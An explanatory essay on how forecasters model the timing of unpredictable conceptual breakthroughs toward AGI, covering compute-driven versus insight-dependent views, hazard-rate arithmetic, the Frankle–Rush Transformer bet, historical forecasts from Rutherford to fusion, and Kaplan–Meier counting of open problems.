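# How AI forecasters model the arrival of unpredictable conceptual breakthroughs

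## What is being forecast, and two views of what drives AI progress

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach stated levels of ability. They focus mostly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. They usually give probabilities over dates, based on the growth of computing power, test scores, the history of other technologies and their own judgment. If AGI depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet, the estimate is hard to make because forecasters have to say how likely the discovery is to come in a given year without knowing what it is.

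Published forecasts differ by decades, partly for this reason. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. By contrast, Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work on the same principles as the human brain, wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that nobody knows when the next major type of AI will arrive, then tentatively guessed "probably 5 to 25 years".

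The two forecasts were made more than a year apart, and the newer one rests on fresh evidence, but that explains only part of the gap between them. Byrnes agrees that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are very impressive, but he thinks they are the wrong class of algorithm and will never become AGI, whatever engineers add to them. For someone who believes this, rapid LLM progress is little evidence about when AGI will arrive. Shared evidence does change people's forecasts. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 within a five-year window, though substantial disagreement remained.

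### Terms

*Compute* is the number of calculations used to train, run or do research on an AI system. An *insight*, or conceptual breakthrough, is a new idea that makes possible what the old ideas could not have achieved, even with more resources. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher concerned with the risks of AGI, lists examples including universal computation, probability distributions and gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps that reduce its errors.

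Whether an idea counts as an insight depends on what would have happened without it, which makes some cases hard to classify. One example is the transformer, the 2017 network design on which LLMs are based. Byrnes points out that performance improves with compute differently in transformers than in LSTMs, an older design, so the transformer's gains did not come only from larger machines. But if LSTMs would have reached the same abilities with enough extra compute, the transformer was a gain in efficiency, which forecasters can count as if it were additional compute (they call the total "effective compute"). The transformer was an insight in the strict sense only if LSTMs would have stalled.

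Forecasters also define AGI differently. Lifland and colleagues track two milestones. One is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than the definition above requires. The other is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Byrnes asks whether a system could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Some apparent disagreements about when AGI will arrive therefore come from forecasting different milestones.

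### The two views

The *compute-driven view* is that AI progress follows mainly from growing compute, with new ideas arriving steadily enough that a forecaster can average them into a trend. The *insight-dependent view* is that a given milestone needs one or more ideas that haven't been found yet, and that trends in resources don't determine when they will be.

The two views differ most clearly in two hypothetical cases. If compute stopped growing, the compute-driven view implies that progress would slow sharply and AGI would arrive later, while the insight-dependent view implies little change, because people could keep looking for the missing idea on existing machines. If compute kept growing but no new ideas came, the compute-driven view implies that AGI would still arrive, perhaps late, while the insight-dependent view implies that AI would get better at familiar kinds of task without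 becoming AGI.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Benson-Tilsen quotes, argues for the compute-driven view. He says AI developers have been increasing compute about four times as fast as they did over most of the field's history. Because they are moving quickly through the range of compute that AGI could plausibly require, the chance of reaching it in any one year is unusually high. Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic, but he notes that it holds only if every necessary input is growing, and he doubts that this is so. He considers original thought about the nature of intelligence to be one of those inputs. Many of the field's new researchers apply and vary existing ideas, and where each insight builds on the one before, adding people barely speeds up progress.

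Recent progress in coding agents gives some support to the view that compute drives AI progress. The agents improved abruptly at the end of 2025, although many commentators had said they would first need a major new ability, such as learning continually on the job. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, could find no progress on any of these supposed blockers. The best explanation he had seen was more data, more compute and more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. This counts against the view that useful agents would have to wait for a new idea. It counts less against Byrnes, whose claim concerns long, open-ended projects, and Wiblin warns that programming is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check so much of the work automatically.

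Another argument is that the ideas behind recent progress were not especially hard to find. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that a decade and a half of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, has not required much new theory. He reports the opinion of Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Two years is a small error in a forecast that spans decades. If the timing of most future ideas is uncertain by a similar amount, averaging them into a trend loses little accuracy, but that premise is disputed.

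Byrnes takes an extreme version of the opposite position. He expects the next type of AI to reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute that went into LLMs in 2022. If he is right, the world already has far more compute than AGI needs, and further growth in compute is almost no help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

Most people's views fall somewhere between these two. Benson-Tilsen says that humanity probably lacks some necessary ideas, "though not super strongly". In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs cannot become AGI and asks how much difference that makes. He uses the rule of thumb that a wait tends to last about as long again as it already has. The last idea as big as the LLM came nine years ago, so the next should take around nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes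 within three. An idea as big as deep learning has a 25% chance of coming within about five years. Alexander adds that laboratories would already have the compute to exploit a new idea, so extrapolating from current LLMs may give roughly the right date for AGI even if LLMs cannot get there. Byrnes would reject at least the last step, because he thinks today's trends would not carry over to a different learning algorithm.

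The two views also don't correspond neatly to early and late dates. Byrnes does not rule out 2030. In the discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave around 20%. Erdil disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about whether AI systems working with a fixed stock of compute could improve AI research fast enough to set off a runaway loop, and neither based his case on a missing idea.

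### Putting the wait into numbers

A forecast in this field is a probability distribution over dates, which gives the probability of arrival by 2030, by 2040 and so on. Its *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Its *tail* is the probability left for dates far beyond the median. Two forecasters can have the same median and still disagree widely about the tail, or about next year.

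The *yearly rate*, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that a discovery arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The simplest assumption is that this rate never changes. To get from the rate to a date, cut the future into very short slices. In each slice the chance that nothing happens is one minus the rate times the length of the slice. Multiplying these chances together over t years gives exp(−rate × t), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. That product is the chance of still waiting, so:

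P(arrival within t years) = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

At a rate of 0.1 per year, the chance that the discovery arrives within ten years is 1 − exp(−0.1 × 10), or about 63%. It is below 100% because the rate applies only while the discovery has not yet been made. The median wait is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the rate, 0.693 / 0.1, or about 6.9 years. The mean wait is longer, at ten years, because a few very long waits pull it up.

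If the rate is constant, waiting without a breakthrough doesn't change the forecast. After ten years in which nothing happens, the chance of arrival in the next ten years is still 63%, and the median is still 6.9 years away. This is reasonable for radioactive atoms, whose decay rate physicists know, but it is a strong assumption for ideas, since nobody knows the rate to begin with and it may change. Benson-Tilsen dislikes such numbers partly for this reason. He says the date of AGI depends on how many people will be doing original research in 15 years, and he has no idea how many that will be.

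### Why the views give differently shaped forecasts

Under the compute-driven view, the forecaster looks for the threshold of compute that AGI requires. Suppose that AGI needs between 9 and 729 times as much compute as developers have now, with every multiple in between equally plausible on a logarithmic scale. According to Wiblin, available compute triples each year. At that pace, developers reach the bottom of the range in two years (3² = 9) and the top in six (3⁶ = 729), so an 81-fold uncertainty about the requirement becomes a four-year uncertainty about the date. Exponential growth narrows the range of dates in this way for any threshold, which is the main reason compute-based forecasts can look so definite.

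Under the insight-dependent view, there is no threshold to approach. The idea could come tomorrow, and the forecaster does not know the yearly rate at which it might arrive. If rates of 0.1 and 0.01 seem equally likely, the forecast is the average of the distributions for the two rates. The high rate supplies most of the probability for early dates, and the low rate extends the tail beyond a century.

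| Illustrative assumption | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, reached in 2 to 6 years | 2.4 years | 4 years | 5.6 years |
| One missing idea, known rate of 0.1 per year | 1.1 years | 6.9 years | 23 years |
| One missing idea, rate either 0.1 or 0.01 per year | 2 years | 18 years | 161 years |

Waiting also moves these forecasts in opposite directions. In the threshold example, the chance of arrival is zero for the first two years and 25% in the third. If AGI still hasn't arrived, the chance rises to 33% in the fourth year, 50% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth, because fewer possible compute requirements remain. When the rate is uncertain, each year without arrival makes the low rate more likely, so the chance of arrival in the next year falls. If compute passes the top of a compute-driven forecaster's range without producing AGI, either the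 estimated requirement was far too low or AGI depends on more than compute.

A threshold gives a narrow forecast only if the forecaster has a fair idea of where it lies. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared several models in a review whose figures, from about 2022, are now outdated. The best-known compute-based model, by Ajeya Cotra, used biology to estimate the compute required, and its estimates ranged from 10^24 to 10^52 calculations. Even with compute tripling every year, crossing that range would take almost six decades. Cotra's model gave AGI, or AI of comparable impact, an 8% chance by 2030 and 47% by 2050. A model that extrapolated the historical pace of insights gave 4% and 8% for the same years, and its median was beyond the year 3000. Some models put more probability on very distant dates, which Epoch AI attributed mostly to futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

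When several ideas must come one after another, arrival in the early years also becomes less likely. Benson-Tilsen's own guesses follow this pattern. He gives 3–10% to the 10 to 15 years after he wrote and another 40–45% to the following 45 or so, with a median around 2075 and a long tail beyond. Ord argues that the evidence cannot settle the date and that a broad distribution is the right response to lasting disagreement among experts. According to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*, Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

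## Turning a breakthrough into a question with a date

All of these forecasts put a probability on a discovery that nobody has made yet. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that such discoveries are logically impossible to predict. If their argument holds in its broadest form, no amount of data would help forecasters predict them.

### Popper and MacIntyre on unpredictable ideas

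Popper made his argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant theories, such as Marx's, whose supporters believe they have found the laws that govern the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
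3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper defended it on the grounds that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing in itself but admitted that it was not a proof, and said he had given a formal proof elsewhere. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were limited. Malthus could not have accounted for what people later learned about producing food and controlling population.

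MacIntyre gave a sharper version in *After Virtue* (1981), using an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is, and the predictor describes a rim, spokes and a hub. But that description is the invention, so there is nothing left to predict. MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent. He specified "radically" because people can combine concepts they already have. In his view, people could imagine flying machines before anyone built one because they already knew what a bird and a machine were.

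The Stone Age predictor's only problem is having to say what a wheel is. Someone else in the camp could give a 5% chance that within ten years one person will move a load that now takes four, without knowing how. That forecast uses only the concepts of a load and a person. So the argument rules out predicting the content of a radically new idea, but not giving a probability that somebody will achieve a stated effect by a given date. McDonough reports that Popper himself accepted some predictions about society, allowing that economists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

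The argument still limits forecasters in two ways. First, they have to be able to describe the effect in concepts they already have. AGI meets this condition because forecasters define it by tasks that humans do, but many consequences of a new idea would not. Second, new knowledge can break any trend, including a trend in compute, just as it undid Malthus's forecast. Forecasters can't estimate how likely that is from logic alone.

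### Predicting which concepts will meet

MacIntyre's exception for combinations of familiar concepts covers a good deal of science, and some researchers try to forecast those combinations directly. Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) did this mainly for quantum computing in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*. They took publications from 1990 to 2023 from OpenAlex, an open database that tags each work with concepts from a fixed hierarchy. For each year, they built a network that links two concepts if enough publications mention both. The threshold rose from two publications in the early 1990s to seven in 2023.

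Their model makes each forecast in two stages. It first estimates the probability that a given pair of concepts will have a link one to five years later. Then it estimates how many publications will mention both concepts if the link exists, and multiplies the two numbers. It works from 59 features of the concepts and of the network around them. At short range the most useful one for predicting links is the Adamic–Adar index, which adds up the neighbours that two concepts share and gives more weight to rare ones:

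Adamic–Adar index = sum, over all shared neighbours, of 1 / log(number of links the neighbour has)

With natural logarithms, a shared neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43 to the index, while one with 1,000 links adds only 0.14. Two concepts connected to the same obscure technique are therefore better candidates for a link than two connected to "algorithm".

The model was right about 97.5% of pairs one year ahead and 95% five years ahead. Those percentages somewhat overstate its skill, because most pairs of concepts are never linked, and a model that always predicted "no link" would also be right most of the time. A better measure is the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen pair that is linked at the later date higher than a randomly chosen pair that is not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model scored at least 0.95 at every horizon. In a stricter test, Maillart and colleagues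 trained the model only on earlier years and tested it on links in 2022 and 2023. They also repeated the exercise for robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. The AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.967, against about 0.90 for earlier models. Forecasts of how strong a link would be were much less accurate, with typical errors of 57% after one year and 82% after five.

This is real predictive success, but a predicted link means only that publications will mention two concepts together. It does not cover what the researchers will find or whether it will work. Part of the accuracy also comes from continuity, since at five years the strongest predictor of a link is that it already exists. Maillart and colleagues say that they forecast precursors of breakthroughs, and they have not yet tested whether the predicted links lead to unusually influential work. The model also forecasts links only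 between concepts that already have a name in the database, so it might have linked "bird" with "machine". A wholly new concept, as "wheel" once was, would appear in the network as a new node, and the model does not predict new nodes.

### Breakthroughs are named afterwards

If forecasters cannot describe the missing idea, they might simply ask whether a breakthrough of some kind will happen by 2030. The trouble is that people usually decide what was a breakthrough years later. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, built a measure that makes the delay easy to see. They scored US patents from 1982 to 2015 on three things:

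- impact, meaning how many later patents cite the invention;
- novelty, meaning how unusual its use of earlier knowledge is;
- disruption, meaning how far later inventors cite it in place of the work that came before it.

They turned each score into a rank between 0 and 1 and combined the three ranks with a generalized mean:

Combined score = ((impact^p + novelty^p + disruption^p) / 3)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the three ranks. To choose p, Ashouri and colleagues used patents by members of the National Inventors Hall of Fame, a US honour for important inventors. The best fit was at the extreme where the score equals the lowest rank. A patent with ranks of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 therefore scores 0.40, although its ordinary average is 0.78.

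Nobody could calculate the score on the day of the invention, because two of its three ingredients depend on what other inventors do after the patent appears. The Hall of Fame, too, honours people whose inventions have already proved important. Even afterwards, whether a patent counts as a breakthrough depends on the definition. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that much of modern biotechnology relies on, stands out for impact and disruption but less so for novelty. A rule that scores a patent by its weakest ingredient therefore gives it a lower score, although few biologists would doubt that it was a breakthrough.

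Experts close to a discovery can miss its importance too. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, was working on machine translation when the Transformer appeared in 2017. In a podcast interview with Potts (2022), Rush recalled seeing right away that it was useful for translation, but doubted having foreseen how important it would become across machine learning. A panel asked at the end of 2017 whether the year had brought a breakthrough in AI might well have said no.

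### Writing a question that somebody can settle

Forecasters get around both problems by asking about a result that people can see at the deadline. For example, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that some AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks by working for customers for a month, with no upgrade to the underlying model. This bears on continual learning, one of the supposed blockers for coding agents, without mentioning it. Without the condition about upgrades, an ordinary new model release could produce the same result. State of AI Report grades its forecasts the following year, so the question has a judge and a deadline, but the graders would still have to decide which tasks count as new and whose measurements to accept.

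A question also needs a rule for partial success, because new ideas often arrive mixed with old ones. On Manifold, a site where people trade on the answers to questions, the market *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* covers the period to the end of 2026. Its creator wrote that a significant fusion of a Transformer with other components would count, as would a language model based on diffusion, which produces text by gradually refining noise, but that a change on the scale of mixture-of-experts, in which only some parts of the network run for each piece of text, would not. The new design must also be significantly better than earlier models. Traders at one point put the chance at 27%.

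Other questions specify who will judge the outcome or how a tie will resolve. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027 …* lists the components that a "transformer-like" design must have and leaves the choice of the most capable model to the question creator's judgment. This allows for bias but ensures an answer. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves as Yes if the contest is too close to call, on the reasoning that no rival has clearly overtaken the Transformer.

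A precise question has a cost, which is that its answer depends on more than the discovery. If the result can come about only through a new idea, then:

P(question resolves Yes) = P(someone finds the idea in time) × P(developers adopt it in time, if found) × P(the judge counts it, if adopted)

If these probabilities are 50%, 60% and 80%, the chance of a Yes is 24%, and someone who read that as the chance of the discovery would underestimate it by about half. They could also overestimate it, because developers may reach the result by scaling up old ideas. This hardly matters for dating AGI, since people want to know when the ability arrives, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the answer to decide between the compute-driven and insight-dependent views.

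### The Frankle–Rush wager

A bet between Rush and another AI researcher, Jonathan Frankle, illustrates these difficulties. Frankle bets that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold the state-of-the-art ...", and Rush bets against it. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition.

Rush explained the reasoning to Potts in October 2022. While preparing a talk on what had changed about Transformers in five years, Rush had concluded that nothing important had changed in the core design. The improvements had come from data, training and extensions. The bet was on whether the next five years would be different. Rush was interested in S4, a quite different kind of model that was doing well on some tasks, and wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still come up with something radically new.

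Even so, Rush already expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid risky design changes. Chip makers then build hardware to suit the Transformer, which makes the alternatives even harder to explore. Rush said the bet was as much about how science progresses, and about "the sociology of science", as about language processing. Rush was worried about the second factor in the formula above. If someone found a better design before 2027 but nobody paid to train it at full size, Frankle could still win.

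"Transformer-like" is the weak point of the wording because the proposition does not define it, so people have had to ask what counts. According to a trader on Manifold, Rush said a mixture-of-experts model counts as a Transformer as long as the experts are Transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion models built mostly from Transformer parts, Rush was unsure and said the two bettors would have to discuss it.

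The hardest case is hybrid models, which combine attention, the Transformer's method of letting every part of a text draw on every other part, with recurrent layers, which process the text in order and carry a running summary forward. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists several recent hybrids, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. Hybrids could match or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks by June 2026, according to Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026).

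If a hybrid led most benchmarks on the day, the winner of the bet would depend on a definition that the bettors never wrote down. The rule in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* would count the hybrid as a Transformer if attention layers did most of the mixing of information between different parts of the text. The rule in the market on significant advances could count the same model as a new architecture. People could also dispute whether attention did most of the mixing, because mathematicians can rewrite some recurrent layers as a simplified form of attention.

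The proposition also covers only the network's design. A Manifold trader who had bet against the Transformer sold that position after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning. If the trader was right, Frankle could win even in a period with many new ideas.

With less than four weeks to go, Frankle looks very likely to win. In June 2026 TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) still described the Transformer as the "reference architecture for serious AI". Two Metaculus users, will_aldred and elifland, turned the wager into a public question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art …* (2024). Forecasters gave the Transformer 72% in autumn 2024 and 98% about a year later, though only 19 people had taken part by then. A similar question from 2020, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be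 state of the art*, was at 94% shortly before it closed in December 2025. Manifold's traders have been less sure, at one point giving Frankle 64%. Rush's best remaining chance is probably that a hybrid leads on 1 January and Frankle agrees it is not Transformer-like.

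## How long past discoveries were awaited, and what was predicted

Frankle and Rush's bet covers about five years. Forecasts of AGI often span decades, so forecasters look to older fields to see how well people predict how long an idea will take to arrive. Each of the nine forecasts below concerned something that still needed an idea, an input such as compute, engine power or money, or both.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | What was missing |
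|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933: power from atoms | No prospect of it | 9 years to a controlled chain reaction | An idea, then money and materials |
| Hilbert, about 1920: transcendence of 2 to the power √2 | Longer than anyone present would live | 10 years | An idea |
| Hilbert, about 1920: Fermat's last theorem | Perhaps the lifetime of the youngest present | 74 years | An idea |
| Hilbert, about 1920: Riemann hypothesis | Within his own lifetime | 106 years | An idea |
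| Heckler, 1984: HIV vaccine ready for testing | 2 years | 3 years to a first US trial, but still no working vaccine | An idea |
| Simon, 1957: computer beats the best chess player | 10 years | 40 years | Mostly compute |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: human flight | 50 years | 2 years | Both |
| Hut, 1997: computer beats the best Go player | Perhaps 100 years or more | 19 years | Both |
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion energy | 20 years | No power station after 71 years | Both |

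### Waits for an idea

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The exact words differ between reports, but the remark was recorded at the time. The Ashburton Guardian, a New Zealand newspaper, printed a version two days later in *Splitting the Atom* (1933).

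Rutherford had a technical reason for his remark. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, which on average took more energy than it released. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends the remark on those grounds, and such proton beams never became a source of power. Rutherford's mistake was to generalize from this method to all methods. The post also reports the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy but played down the prospect for fear of a terrible new weapon, which would mean that one of the best-known failed forecasts in science was insincere.

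Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist staying in London, read about the speech and worked out what a power source would need. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the chain would grow. Szilard said the idea came to him while he was waiting at a traffic light. Jardine notes in *A Point of View* that he dated it to 12 September in one version of the story and to early October in the other. His 1934 patent application is firmer evidence, and shows that he had the general scheme but no element that would make it work. He suggested beryllium, among other elements, but the reaction he proposed would have absorbed energy. In a recollection recorded by Web of Stories, a physicist attributes this mistake to the inaccurate atomic weights of the time.

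The missing discovery was nuclear fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits into two large pieces. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons in the mid-1930s, according to the review *Nuclear fission* (2026), but physicists took the products for new elements heavier than uranium. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that the products included barium, whose atomic number is roughly half that of uranium. Fermi and colleagues ran the first controlled chain reaction four years later. An observer in 1937 would have seen almost no progress towards atomic power, although physicists had been producing fission for years without recognising it.

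Even after Hahn and Strassmann's result, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* on the website If Anyone Builds It. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%. The eventual success shows that "moonshine" was a bad forecast, but it doesn't show that 10% was, since one in ten such events should happen.

David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the early twentieth century, made three forecasts in one lecture around 1920. They concerned three statements that nobody had proved:

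- the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed;
- Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2;
- the claim that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

Hilbert was very hopeful that he would live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, because mathematicians had recently made much progress on it. He thought Fermat's last theorem seemed to need entirely new methods, so perhaps only the youngest people in the room would see a proof. He predicted that nobody present would live to see the third statement settled.

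The problems were solved in exactly the reverse order. Rodion Kuzmin proved the third statement in 1930, and in 1934 Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved the general theorem behind it. Hilbert was alive for both results. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994. A mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude.

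The story is third-hand. Carl Ludwig Siegel, who came to Hilbert's university as a student in 1919, remembered the lecture, Constance Reid included his memory in a biography of Hilbert, and Cosgrave quotes the passage in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*. Scientific American notes that Hilbert had called the transcendence proof "very difficult", which supports part of the story. His optimism about the Riemann hypothesis is harder to confirm. Derbyshire (2003), in *Prime Obsession*, repeats another second-hand story, in which someone asked Hilbert what he would do if he woke after sleeping for several centuries. He said he would ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. His answer suggests he did not expect a proof within 20 years, though he may have changed his mind between the two occasions.

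Forecasters can also think a problem needs only some input, such as a material, when it needs a new idea. On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US secretary of health and human services, announced that researchers had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years", according to the statement that McGinnis (1984), a health official, sent to colleagues. She cited a new process for mass-producing the virus. This removed one obstacle, but the larger one was that the usual ways of making a vaccine do not work against HIV, because it changes very quickly and hides well inside the body's own cells.

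The science journalist Judith Randal was sceptical at the time, answering the announcement with "Not so fast" in a piece that MIT Technology Review later reprinted. Heckler eventually agreed. In a recollection quoted on the site of National History Day, a school history contest, she said the two-year figure came from Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had identified the virus, and that nobody then knew how much trouble the virus's replication would cause.

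Taken literally, the forecast was off by only about a year, because a first candidate vaccine entered human trials in the United States in 1987. But people wanted a vaccine that worked, and 42 years later there is none. Later accounts make the forecast look worse than it was by blurring the difference between a candidate vaccine and a working one. In the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*, a timeline of the early AIDS years, Heckler's hope is described as being that a vaccine "could be produced within two years".

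### Waits for an input, or for both

Early computer chess mainly lacked computing power. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would beat the best human player within ten years, but it took 40. The basic method, searching ahead through possible moves and scoring the positions they lead to, dates from the 1950s. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined that method with decades of refinement and special chips that could examine about 200 million positions a second. Simon had the right kind of method in mind but badly underestimated how much computing it would take.

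About two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Go has far more possible moves than chess, and programs had no good way to tell who was winning in the middle of a game. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, said brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless" for it. According to a later newspaper story quoted by a reader on Slashdot, a computer would need an estimated 30,000 years to look as far ahead in Go as Deep Blue could in three seconds of chess, and faster machines alone would not solve the problem.

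These experts were right that Go needed a new idea. In 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone won a tournament with one. The program played many partly random games from a position to the end, counted how often each side won, and played more games from the moves that were doing well. It therefore did not need a human rule for judging the position. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported soon afterwards that a new algorithm could take on strong human players. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone head start, according to *Notch one more for computers*. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks that estimated who was winning, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The networks needed far more compute than anyone could have given a Go program in 1997.

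Hut expected a very long wait because no suitable method was known, but two suitable ideas arrived within 20 years. A forecaster who had only extrapolated computer speed, using the search methods of 1997, would also have got the date wrong, probably by expecting it much too late.

Wilbur Wright made a forecast about his own work. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, which Aviation Quotations reproduces, he confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". On 17 December 1903 the brothers made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet, as *The Beginning of Human Flight* records. The only evidence for the 1901 remark is later recollection, and the number varies. Time quotes Wilbur as saying "a thousand years". He was also accepting a medal for flying when he gave the speech, so he had a reason to make his earlier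 pessimism sound amusing.

Wilbur did have reason to be pessimistic, because the gliders that the Wrights tested in 1901 did not lift or steer as well as they had expected. When Octave Chanute, an engineer and glider builder, introduced Wilbur's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* that year, he said that inventors had to solve the problem of safety or stability before they could apply a motor. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, measured lift for themselves and worked out how to control a turning aircraft. They also needed an engine that was light enough for its power, and had one built in their own shop. Wilbur's 50-year forecast was too long largely because he and his brother went on to solve these problems themselves.

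Fusion power is the opposite case. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The forecast seemed plausible because fission had gone from discovery to a working reactor in four years. Physicists then found that plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, escapes from magnetic fields in many ways they had not foreseen. They needed new ideas to contain it, as well as stronger magnets and very expensive machines. No power station runs on fusion yet. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel, but far less than the lasers had drawn from the electricity supply.

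### Why famous cases cannot supply a rate

These cases can't show how large forecasting errors usually are, or whether experts are usually too pessimistic, because people chose them for being surprising. Writers still quote Rutherford because he was wrong, but few quote a scientist who correctly said in 1933 that some problem would take at least 50 years. Hilbert's guess about Fermat's last theorem and the youngest people in his audience was fairly good, since a 20-year-old there would have been about 94 when Wiles proved the theorem, but people tell the story for his other two guesses.

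This effect can be strong. Suppose 100 scientists each say their problem will take at least 50 years, and 10 see it solved within a decade. If later writers quote all 10 of those and only 5 of the other 90, a reader will find 15 forecasts, 10 of which failed badly. The failure rate will look like 67% when it was really 10%. Optimistic forecasts are remembered just as selectively. People remember Heckler's vaccine forecast and Bhabha's fusion forecast, and forget the many projects that finished roughly on time.

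The cases are still useful as counterexamples. They show that people close to a problem can overestimate the wait by a factor of 25, as Wright did, or underestimate it by a factor of 4, as Simon did. They don't show how often either happens. To learn that, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. The set has to include cases where the breakthrough hasn't happened yet.

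### Counting the problems that are still open

A *survival curve* shows what share of problems is still unsolved after a given number of years. Open problems make the curve harder to draw because nobody knows how long they will last. If a problem has been open for 20 years, we know only that its wait is longer than 20 years.

The *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, makes use of that partial information. It counts an open problem for as long as anyone has observed it and then drops it from the count without treating it as solved. At each age when someone solved a problem, the estimate uses only the problems still under observation:

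Share unsolved at age t = product, over each age up to t at which someone solved a problem, of (1 − problems solved at that age / problems still under observation just before it)

The five problems in this table are invented, and the year is 2026.

| Problem | Posed | Solved | Years observed | Under observation just before | Share unsolved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1990 | 2000 | 10 | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
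| B | 2006 | Still open | 20 | 4 | 80%, no change |
| C | 1970 | 2000 | 30 | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| D | 1976 | Still open | 50 | 2 | 53%, no change |
| E | 1900 | 1980 | 80 | 1 | 53% × 0 = 0% |

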